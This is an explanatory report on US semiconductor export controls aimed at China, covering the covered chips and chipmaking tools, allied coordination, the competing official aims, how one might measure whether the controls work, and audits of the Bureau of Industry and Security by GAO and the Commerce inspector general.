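# Assessing the effectiveness of semiconductor export controls and the alignment of allied countries

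## What do semiconductor export controls restrict, and which countries matter?

Semiconductor export controls require companies to get a government license before selling certain chips, chipmaking machines, or related software and services to certain places or buyers. The United States had long blocked sales to particular Chinese companies, and in October 2022 it began restricting whole classes of chips and machines for all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, enforces the rules and normally writes them. According to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service background report for legislators, the controls' stated purpose is to keep the American lead in advanced chips and AI and to slow China's development of rival capabilities, including in defense and intelligence.

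Advanced chips matter to AI because training a large model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar processors do this arithmetic in parallel, with thousands linked in one data center. A country with fewer or slower chips can train fewer large models and serve fewer users. The same hardware goes into supercomputers that model nuclear explosions and missile flight. In July 2025 the US design-software company Cadence pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had blacklisted in 2015 for supporting supercomputing programs and related nuclear activities. Chinese policy also seeks to use commercial advances for military purposes, so US officials put little trust in a buyer's civilian label.

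### Who supplies the chips and the machines

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design chips but own no chip factories. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates most of the advanced ones, and Samsung in South Korea runs a competing foundry, or contract chip factory. Each processor sits beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor from idling. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States lead the HBM market.

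Chipmaking equipment comes from even fewer suppliers. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps. Deposition tools lay down thin films, lithography machines print the circuit pattern with light, etching tools cut it, and metrology tools measure the result. Three American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Japan's Tokyo Electron are strong in everything except lithography, where ASML in the Netherlands dominates. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. It also makes most of the world's deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which print through a film of water, and Nikon in Japan makes the rest. ASML in turn depends on two German companies, Zeiss for its optics and Trumpf for the lasers in its EUV machines.

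Where American and Japanese machines compete, a ban on sales by US companies alone may just shift orders to Tokyo Electron. No US company makes lithography machines comparable to ASML's, so the US government can restrict their sale only through the Dutch government or by claiming legal authority over the American technology inside them. The Chinese companies that come up most often are SMIC, the largest foundry; the memory makers CXMT and YMTC; and Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of AI chips.

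### Kinds of control

A countrywide control depends only on the item and the destination. Since December 2024, a seller has needed a license to send HBM to any buyer in China. For AI processors, BIS sets a threshold based on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, to stop sellers from avoiding the threshold by shipping several small chips in place of a large one.

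End-user controls depend on who is buying. BIS keeps an Entity List of organizations, including Huawei and SMIC, that exporters need a license to supply, and it often refuses the license. A weakness of the list is that it covers only the organizations it names. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium, and BIS did not list the new company, which resumed working with American suppliers. The Congressional Research Service noted that as of September 2025 CXMT was not on the list either and could buy US equipment, though it leads China's effort to make HBM.

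An end-use control restricts an item according to its purpose. A seller may ship an etching tool without a license to a Chinese factory that makes older chips, but needs a license for the same tool if it knows that the factory makes advanced chips. This knowledge standard limits a company's responsibility for what its customers do later, although exporters must heed the warning signs that BIS publishes.

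The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment, even if the goods never enter the United States. In 2020 BIS used it to cover chips that any firm in the world made for Huawei with American tools, and in December 2024 it extended the rule to chipmaking equipment. The rule could in principle cover almost all such equipment, because ASML's lithography machines and Tokyo Electron's etchers rely on some American technology, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. However, BIS exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls.

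A separate rule, known as *de minimis*, covers foreign-made products that contain American parts. A product bound for China generally escapes US jurisdiction if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value. BIS can remove that allowance, and in November 2026 it did so for AI chips going to certain data centers. An American chip now stays under that control even after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

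Controls on servicing apply to machines that China already owns. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate tools and swap worn parts. US rules bar American toolmakers from doing this work at China's advanced factories, but their Dutch and Japanese competitors are still allowed to. Some experts think the tools would stop working within a year if all foreign toolmakers withdrew their support. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the field engineers are local Chinese hires who would stay and work for the factories directly. Spare parts for lithography machines look much harder to replace than the engineers.

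### The US rules since 2022

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licenses for Nvidia's best AI chips of the time, the A100 and H100, and for equipment that makes advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which transferred data to other chips at 400 gigabytes a second, below the rule's limit of 600. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. In October 2023, BIS replaced the link-speed test with limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which covered both chips. It also extended the control to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. A month later, Nvidia announced the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that fell just under the new limits.

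The December 2024 rules went furthest in restricting chip manufacturing. Besides the HBM control and the wider foreign direct product rule, BIS added 140 Chinese organizations to the Entity List. In 2026, ChinaTalk could find no later substantial change to the equipment controls. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into three tiers for chip licensing. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

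Policy on chip sales then moved back and forth. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that federal law forbids BIS to charge fees for export licenses and that the Constitution bars export taxes, but it left open whether the arrangement breached either. China's government raised security concerns about the H20. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that by December 2025 the administration was moving to license the H200 as well. The H200's TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20.

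The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent time on it in a foreign data center. Exporters now need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, at a single site or across data centers that work as one network. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule exempts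 commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

The same rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to unlicensed buyers. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. A third change affects foundries and chip packagers. They must presume that an advanced chip they make for an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip, and designers in certain countries have fewer ways to rebut that presumption. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes this as the return of a Biden-era barrier that officials had not fully enforced, meant to stop Chinese shell companies from ordering chips from TSMC and Samsung.

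### What China can buy in December 2026

| Item | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200 | Closed |
| H200 | Open case by case, with a license |
| H20 and AMD's MI308 | License required; BIS approved sales in August 2025 |
| Rented computing on advanced chips abroad | License required above the November threshold |
| High-bandwidth memory | License required for any buyer in China |
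| EUV lithography machines | Closed |
| DUV immersion lithography machines | Partly open; the most capable lithography tools China can still buy |
| Equipment and materials for older kinds of chip | Largely open |

The position on the H200 comes from *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), a 4 December article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. McGuire notes that the rules do not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms in the United States, so suppliers can sell without a license to Aivres, the US affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur.

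Almost all of this is regulation, which an administration can rewrite on its own authority. The AI Overwatch Act would put part of it into statute. Its House sponsor, Brian Mast, wants Congress to review chip sales to adversaries much as it has reviewed arms sales since 1976. The version he offered in June 2026, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would set two thresholds. BIS would have to refuse every license for chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more. The H200 falls below that threshold, while Nvidia's Blackwell B200, at about 36,000, exceeds it. For chips first sold after 1 January 2026, the threshold would drop to 4,800, and lower still for dense designs. A future chip could therefore be slower than the H200 and still be illegal to sell to China, which would end the cycle of redesigned chips.

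Weaker chips, including the H200 and H20, would remain eligible for a license, but BIS would have to send Congress the application and national-security certifications 30 days before approving it. Under the June text, Congress could stop the sale during those 30 days by enacting a joint resolution, though a president who favored the sale could veto it. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), the companion bill of April, includes the 30-day wait but no such resolution. Both texts would also cancel existing licenses and freeze new ones until two weeks after the administration delivers an AI strategy to Congress. If those clauses survive, H200 sales would stop at least temporarily.

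The bill had not become law by 8 December 2026. That day, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the House's annual defense bill included it and two other export-control measures, one of them the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. It also reported that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. In January a House committee had approved a Blackwell ban of at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026), but the December reports put the ban at 18 months or more.

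### Why no treaty body settles the matter

During the Cold War, a committee of Western governments known as COCOM could veto a member's sale of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has no such power. The 42 member states agree on common lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses, but each decides under its own law which exports to license. Adding an item to the lists requires consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block any addition that would hurt it or China. Agreement on new technology has been hard to reach since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, is not a member.

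Supplier governments have therefore acted one by one. The United States negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, and both adopted national controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, though the Congressional Research Service found that differences in coverage and licensing remain. In the European Union, each member state issues its own export licenses and may add items to the common list, so the Dutch government could restrict ASML's machines without waiting for other members. No international body can rule that one country's controls fall short of another's. If the United States thinks Dutch or Japanese controls fall short of its own, it can negotiate or withdraw the exemption that keeps those countries' machines outside its foreign direct product rule.

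## What would count as the controls working?

Officials have given several aims for the semiconductor controls, and the same result can count as success under one and failure under another. Anyone judging the controls has to pick an aim before looking at the data.

### The aims officials have stated

The narrowest aim is to keep certain capabilities from the Chinese military. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release of 7 October 2022 for the first countrywide rules, linked those capabilities to weapons of mass destruction, autonomous military systems, military planning and human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, described the same aim three weeks later at CNAS, a Washington think tank. In the event transcript, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce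 Alan F. Estevez* (2022), he said the actions were "purely about national security" and not meant to destroy China's economy, and that he had no objection to China making chips for car airbags.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had already set a much wider aim on 16 September. The United States used to follow a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead, so the limit on what China could buy rose as technology advanced. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*, Sullivan (2022) dropped that approach for advanced chips and called for "as large of a lead as possible". This aim has no natural stopping point, because civilian as well as military progress in China narrows the lead.

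By 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security was listing two primary objectives in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024): to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare, and to impair its effort to build its own chip industry. Slowing AI development means limiting how much computing Chinese developers can use, wherever the chips are, which is also the purpose of the November 2026 rule on remote access.

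In July 2025 the Trump administration added an aim that favours selling some chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 by saying the United States wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", Quartz reported. The White House AI adviser, David Sacks, said the sales would deprive Huawei of business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). When BIS eased its licensing policy for the more powerful H200 in January 2026, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). President Trump also cited jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers,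 according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

Some controls have served as leverage in negotiations, and a control imposed for that purpose works if the government gets something in return for lifting it. In July 2025 BIS dropped a license requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms, the Congressional Research Service reported. *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, found that officials were by then describing the H20 ban as leverage too. Lutnick linked the ban's reversal to magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate that there would be no such trade.

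### Where the aims conflict

The conflict is clearest in the case of the H20. Lutnick saw each sale as keeping a Chinese developer on American technology. Senator Elissa Slotkin wrote to him on 29 July 2025 that every chip sent to China narrows the gap between the two countries' militaries. She compared the sales to giving the Soviet Union nuclear material and asked him to reverse the decision immediately (Slotkin, 2025). She and Lutnick could have agreed on how many H20s China bought and still disagreed about whether the policy was working.

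In December 2025, days after Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales, Sacks said in a television interview that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence, and he sounded unsure that allowing sales would work. China's refusal to buy works against a policy of selling it chips, but for someone who wants to limit Chinese computing, it is as good as a ban.

Rhodium Group calls the Biden-era policy "freeze-in-place" and sees the H20 decision as a move back toward a sliding scale. If Huawei makes a better chip, the limit stays where it is under a freeze, and the United States may have a reason to tighten controls on Huawei's suppliers. Under a sliding scale, it has a reason to let Nvidia sell better chips to China. Rhodium points out that loosening U.S. rules whenever Chinese chips improve gives Beijing one more reason to support Chinese chipmakers.

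The H200 rule also sets a much easier test than Sullivan's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of the number shipped to US customers. The stated purpose of its conditions is to keep the buyer country's advanced computing from exceeding US capabilities or supply in a way that would harm US security. If China's computing capacity rose from a tenth of America's to half, the policy could still meet this 2026 test despite failing Sullivan's 2022 standard.

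The aims do not always conflict. Controls on chipmaking equipment hold back Huawei's factories, which suits both those who want to limit China's computing and those who want Nvidia to outsell Huawei. Rhodium expected the administration to keep these controls for that reason. But limiting the whole country's computing may not deny chips to the military, which needs far fewer of them. A control could cut China's total supply by nine-tenths and still leave enough for a weapons laboratory. *Balancing the Ledger*, an early assessment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, reports that Chinese military institutions have bought controlled Nvidia chips in small batches.

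### Five steps from rule to result

Whatever the aim, a control has to work through a chain of steps, and the evidence gets thinner along the way.

| Step | What governments or outsiders can observe | What they must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal coverage | Rule texts, performance thresholds, names on the Entity List | Whether uncontrolled goods can do the same job |
| Compliance | License decisions, penalties, completed inspections | Violations that nobody caught; applications that companies never filed |
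| Flow of goods | Customs records, company sales | Diverted goods; computing rented abroad |
| Chinese capability | Chips on sale, published AI models | Production volume, defect rates, cost, origin of the parts |
| Military or strategic effect | Some military purchases, weapons on display | Whether the missing chips made a difference |

Legal coverage is the easiest step to check, but on its own it is weak evidence that the controls work. Estevez said that if he stops an American firm from shipping something available everywhere, "I'm really not doing anything." Assessing this problem, known as foreign availability, requires comparing products as well as reading rules.

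Compliance data can mislead even when they are accurate. Estevez disputed the claim that BIS approved 95% of license applications for China and put the figure nearer 67%. He added that companies do not apply when they know BIS will refuse, and that the high approval figures left out applications BIS had returned with questions, most of which were never resubmitted. A stricter rule could therefore raise the approval rate by discouraging applications that BIS would have refused. Counts of completed inspections can also mislead, because they leave out the buyers BIS did not reach. BIS needs the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a buyer, and in 2022 it had one export control officer in Beijing, though Estevez stressed that analysts and agents supported that officer. Under the policy of October 2022, a buyer whose government blocks a check for 60 days goes on an Unverified List, and after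 a further 60-day process BIS can move it to the Entity List.

At the third step, customs records omit smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies do abroad. When a Chinese company trains a model in a Malaysian data center, the chips it uses appear in Malaysia's imports.

Observers can see a finished Chinese product without always knowing how China made it. Huawei used two little-known design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, to obtain the central dies of its Ascend chips from TSMC, according to Rhodium. Counting those chips as Chinese-made would overrate China's factories, and they are part of the reason estimates of Ascend production for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 700,000 or more. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy. Its success therefore reflected the loopholes and purchases of earlier years more than the rules in force when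 the model appeared.

Outsiders have to rely almost entirely on inference to judge the controls' effect on China's military. In 2022 Sullivan could point to Russia, which he said had resorted to using chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. But Russia was at war, and its opponents could capture that equipment and open it up. Outsiders can't inspect Chinese weapons that way. Even if they found an old chip in a missile, they would still need to know whether the designers had wanted a better one.

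### Compared with what?

The effect of a control is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which economists call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, but ignoring it can reverse the conclusion about whether a control worked.

In a hypothetical case, Chinese factories make 100,000 AI chips in the year before the controls and 200,000 three years later. Without the controls, they would have made 400,000.

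- Effect of the controls: 200,000 − 400,000 = −200,000 chips
- Before-and-after change: 200,000 − 100,000 = +100,000 chips

The controls cut China's output to half of what it would have been without them, yet the before-and-after comparison makes them look as if they helped China. The comparison combines growth of 300,000 that would have happened anyway with a loss of 200,000 from the controls. It has the wrong sign whenever the growth is larger than the loss.

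The answer depends just as much on the 400,000, which is a guess. Suppose that without controls Chinese companies would have kept buying from Nvidia, leaving Huawei short of customers, and Chinese factories would have made only 150,000 chips. The controls would then have raised Chinese output by 50,000. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that China would have imported 500,000 chips without controls and 50,000 with them. If all the chips are equally good, China gets 250,000 new chips under the controls and would have had 650,000 without them. The controls would have met one of BIS's two objectives of December 2024 by cutting China's supply of new computing by more than half, but failed at the other by helping China's chip industry.

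Disputes about the controls often depend on this missing number. Rhodium argues that the October 2022 rules "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. The Congressional Research Service points out that China had already adopted a plan in 2014 to build a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. Both can be right, but only growth beyond what the 2014 plan would have produced counts against the controls. Extending the pre-2022 trend is an obvious way to estimate what the plan would have produced, though stockpiling by Chinese companies distorts the estimate.

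Advocates of controls also make counterfactual claims. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, said that ending the controls entirely would cut America's computing advantage over China from nearly 30 times to 4 times, according to The Daily Wire's *Will President Trump Sell Advanced AI Chips to China*. His claim has the right form because it compares a world with controls to one without, but the figure of 4 is a forecast that nobody can test while the controls remain.

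### Delaying China and stopping it

A control stops a rival if the rival never gains the capability, and delays the rival if it gains the capability later than it otherwise would. BIS's "policy of denial" for some licenses only covers what suppliers may sell, so it cannot stop China from building the restricted items itself.

The Cold War committee COCOM delayed the Soviet bloc's acquisition of technology but did not prevent it, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, which concludes that policymakers should expect today's controls to slow China rather than stop it. The ban on EUV lithography probably comes closest to stopping China, but even there the result is mixed. CSIS thought the ban should in principle keep China from making chips at the two- and three-nanometer generations, but it also cited a former TSMC vice president, Burn Lin, who said in October 2023 that SMIC should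 be able to reach five nanometers with the older machines it already had. CSIS expected this to mean lower yields (the share of chips that work) and higher costs. China could therefore get fairly close to the restricted capability without EUV machines.

The size of a delay also changes over time. Stockpiles hide a control's effect at first, because factories keep running on parts and machines they bought earlier. Rhodium thought in mid-2025 that it was too soon to declare the controls a failure, partly because the equipment restrictions needed more time to show results. Later, adaptation can reduce the effect. Chinese developers prefer Nvidia partly because its CUDA software is mature and easier to use than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Huawei is reportedly building a translation layer so that programs written for CUDA will run on its Ascend chips. It took a similar approach with its phone system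 HarmonyOS, which ran Android apps until 2024, when Huawei launched a version wholly independent of Android.

If that effort succeeds, the effect of the controls could reverse. Suppose they leave China with less computing power for five years but give Huawei the customers and software it needs to become a strong competitor by year ten. Evaluators would judge the controls a success in year three, but in year twelve they might find China ahead of where it would have been without the controls. Lifting the controls then would not restore China's earlier dependence.

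Even a correctly measured delay has to be weighed against the harm the controls cause. American companies lose sales, and China retaliates. It barred operators of key infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips in May 2023 and restricted exports of gallium and germanium that July. Its rare earth restrictions in 2025 threatened production lines around the world, according to Rhodium. This harm also has to be compared with what would have happened without the controls. The Congressional Research Service notes that China restricts foreign firms' access to its market as its own firms catch up, so American suppliers would have lost some of those sales anyway.

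### Delay or long-run leadership as the test

The case for judging the controls by delay begins with the view that China will stop relying on American technology whatever Washington does. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) argues that chip sales are unlikely to create lasting dependence, and Rhodium likewise doubts that Beijing would rely on its main adversary for its security. If so, the United States can influence when China becomes self-sufficient but not whether it does. It also has the most influence over computing power. American Action Forum lists data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people as Chinese advantages in AI, and computing power as one of the few inputs that is both scarce and open to supply controls. If AI changes warfare within a few years, being behind during those years could matter more than who leads the chip industry in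 2040. Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under Biden, spoke of achieving much of the policy's goal in "five or six years", which gives evaluators a timeframe for judging it.

The case for judging the controls by long-run leadership is that lost sales can slow American firms too. Chip companies fund the next generation of products from sales of the current one, and China is the largest customer for many American firms. *Balancing the Ledger*, from CSIS, warned that lost market share could over time undermine the companies whose lead the controls are supposed to protect. It called the idea that the United States and its allies can significantly slow China "a hypothesis—nothing more". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the controls delay China by three years and lost revenue delays American firms by one. The American lead then grows by only two years. If lost revenue delays American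 firms by four years instead, their lead shrinks by a year, even though the controls delayed China. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026), also from CSIS, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining narrow restrictions with sustained investment at home.

Lutnick's argument for dependence is a more ambitious version of the leadership case, and it also requires that the United States be able to use China's dependence. A guest on the newsletter ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* asked whether it ever could, and how dependent China would let itself become. If the United States could not use that dependence, it would have gained revenue but no leverage.

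Delay is a more practical test of the controls than American leadership. Leadership is what the United States ultimately wants, but it has too many causes to serve as a measure of one policy. Sullivan's 2022 strategy had four parts: investment in research and industry, talent, protection of technology, and alliances. Export controls were only one piece of the protection part. If American companies still lead in 2035, the reason may be the $52 billion that Congress provided for chip manufacturing and research, the engineers who immigrated, or a rival's mistakes. A test based on delay can still count American firms' losses directly, in years or revenue, without waiting to see who leads.

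## Who evaluates the controls, and what have they been asked to find out?

Most official reviews of the semiconductor controls examine how well BIS does its job, and few examine how the controls have affected China. A request from two senators in January 2024 shows how the question about China can be dropped before a review is finished.

Senators Mitt Romney and Maggie Hassan, who led a subcommittee on emerging threats and spending, wrote to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They asked how effective the October 2022 rule, as amended a year later, had been in "preventing China from either acquiring or developing the capacity to manufacture" advanced chips (Senator Romney's office, 2024). They took this wording from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, which had recommended such a study in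 its 2023 annual report.

The letter then listed five narrower questions about BIS's progress, cooperation among US agencies, allied help against diversion, allies' own controls, and companies' difficulties in complying. GAO could have answered all five in full without learning whether China had obtained or made fewer advanced chips.

GAO published *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* on 2 December 2024, one day after the senators' deadline. The report states that the auditors "did not assess effectiveness of the rules in achieving their objectives".

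| What the senators asked | What GAO reported |
|---|---|
| Have the rules kept China from acquiring or making advanced chips? | No assessment |
| How far has BIS got in implementing the rules? | A detailed account of how BIS wrote, revised and applied three rules |
| How well do US agencies work together? | A chart of what each of seven departments does, without a judgment of how well they cooperate |
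| Do allies help to stop diversion? | A few examples of contact, such as an April 2024 information-sharing network with Japan and South Korea |
| How do allies' own controls limit sales to China? | Little beyond companies' complaints that some partners' rules differ and others have none |
| Do companies have trouble complying, and what more should be done? | Ten kinds of difficulty and six kinds of BIS response, but no recommendations |

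The report does not explain why its scope is narrower than the letter's. It says only that members of Congress had asked GAO how the rules were developed and implemented, and about private-sector compliance. Its addressees include Senator Chuck Schumer, who had not signed the January letter. GAO usually settles the scope of a study with the requesters after a letter arrives, so they may have dropped the question about China at that stage. Secrecy alone would not explain the omission, because the senators had allowed for a classified annex.

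GAO also split the work. On its summary page, *Export Controls* (2024), it promised one further report on enforcement and BIS's dealings with key foreign partners, and another on BIS's processes and resources. The resources report came out in June 2025, but the report on enforcement and foreign partners does not appear to have been made public, which leaves the senators' two questions about allies largely unanswered. As GAO described them, neither report would have measured the controls' effect on China.

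GAO's evidence on compliance came mostly from people with a stake in the answer. The auditors interviewed four chip companies, one outside lawyer and two industry associations, and analyzed BIS's summaries of 145 public comments. One complaint was that two engineers could read the same provision in completely different ways. This is a reasonable way to learn which parts of a rule confuse companies, but a poor way to find violations, since few companies would volunteer them. BIS officials told GAO that industry was generally complying and pointed to the license applications that companies had filed, but a company evading the rules would not file one.

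Two companies told GAO in interviews that weak international coordination hurts American toolmakers more than American chip designers, because the toolmakers have strong foreign competitors. Interviewees and commenters also said that customers were replacing American products with foreign ones. GAO did not test these claims against sales data.

### Inside the Bureau of Industry and Security

GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), the June report on resources, compared BIS's staff with its workload. BIS's budget roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024 (a 52% increase after inflation), and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office that protects American information and communications supply chains, a separate mission from export control.

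| BIS staff and work | Fiscal 2013 | Most recent year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions in the licensing and rule-writing branch | 217 | 218 (2024) | +0.5% |
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 (2023) | +53% |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 (2023) | +151% |
| Positions in the enforcement branch | 171 | 247 (2024) | +44% |
| End-use checks | 1,033 | 1,509 (2023) | +46% |

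Checks on buyers grew about as fast as the enforcement staff, while the number of applications the licensing branch handled rose by half and the branch gained one position. These figures do not prove that reviews got worse because, as GAO pointed out, they leave out how long each task takes and how many people it needs. BIS last made a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. BIS told GAO that it had used a staffing model for its March 2024 estimate of its needs, but it did not include the model in the material it gave GAO.

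The departments of Defense, Energy and State review license applications, but GAO found that few of their staff can open the classified site where BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers. Officials from the reviewing agencies told GAO they had at times recommended denying a license just to start the dispute process, in which everyone receives more information. A count of disagreements in the license statistics would therefore overstate how often the other departments thought a sale dangerous.

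Approvals can also be misleading. Defense officials said BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the agencies had agreed to those conditions. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said the conditions were redundant or did not apply to the sale. An evaluator who treats "approved with conditions" as a sign that a sale was safeguarded would have to read the license BIS finally issued. The Commerce Department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, which included a long-term workforce plan and consultation before BIS changes conditions. The report covers BIS's licensing of all goods with civilian and military uses, so it does not show how BIS handled chips or chipmaking equipment specifically.

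The Commerce Department's inspector general, an independent auditor within the department, had access to BIS's case files. The inspector general's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed all 642 post-shipment checks that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. In these checks, an export control officer visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as promised.

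BIS had left 99 of the 642 checks open in its database. It had never carried out 23 of them, which covered goods worth about $1.75 million. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but staff had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor, and half had been open for more than a year. Thirteen had unsatisfactory results, but staff had not put the Chinese parties on BIS's watch list. BIS managers did not know about the backlog until the auditors told them, partly because the database does not send reminders.

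The audit also compares the 642 checks with 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or about seven checks per 100,000 shipments. That ratio does little to help judge the chip controls, because the total includes ordinary goods that need no license. The share of licensed chip and equipment shipments that BIS checked would be more informative, but the audit does not give it. The auditors blacked out sensitive details at BIS's request, so the public version does not show what kinds of goods the 23 missed checks involved.

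The audit also does not report how many of the 642 checks found a buyer in compliance. That number would not show how common violations are anyway, because BIS picks shipments it already considers risky. BIS approved 62 checks in fiscal 2022 and 238 in fiscal 2023, which began just before it adopted its policy of penalizing buyers whose governments block inspections. The policy may have made more visits possible, although not every approved check is completed.

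BIS accepted the inspector general's recommendations but rejected the wording of the headline finding, which called its enforcement toward China and Hong Kong inadequate. It argued that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. The inspector general replied that they are BIS's main way of verifying that buyers have not diverted goods. BIS has a point about the wording, since the audit did not examine the agency's criminal cases, penalties or license decisions. But BIS did not dispute the count of missed and unfinished checks.

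### Congress's investigators and BIS's own reports

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published two reports in 2024. Its report on BIS called export control enforcement "inadequate at every level", according to *Senate Committee Releases Report Assessing Commerce's Enforcement*, a summary by the law firm Miller Chevalier. Tom's Hardware's *US Senate finds Commerce Department's efforts to enact bans and sanction inadequate* reported that BIS had 11 export control officers worldwide and too few China experts and Chinese speakers. The subcommittee recommended more money for BIS and larger fines for violators. BIS requested an extra $132 million for fiscal 2026, partly for almost 200 enforcement agents and 18 export control officers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025).

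The subcommittee described BIS's funding since 2010 as mostly stagnant, while GAO found that the budget had doubled since 2013. The two are easier to reconcile given that about 60% of the increase came in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS spent much of that on its response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and on the new supply-chain office.

The other report examined chip companies. According to Kharon's *Senate Calls Out Semiconductor Industry for Weak Export Control Compliance*, the subcommittee's majority staff called the industry's efforts to improve compliance "abjectly lacking" and said some companies made only cursory checks on their customers. The investigation concerned chips reaching Russia, often through distributors, so its findings are not about China. They still weaken the assurance BIS officials gave GAO, because a company can file every required license application and still know little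 about where its distributors send the chips.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has a broader remit than any of these auditors. It holds hearings and sends Congress a yearly report on the security implications of trade with China. In 2023, it recommended that GAO, rather than the commission itself, assess the results of the chip rules. GAO later listed the commission's 2023 report among its background sources but did not carry out the recommended assessment.

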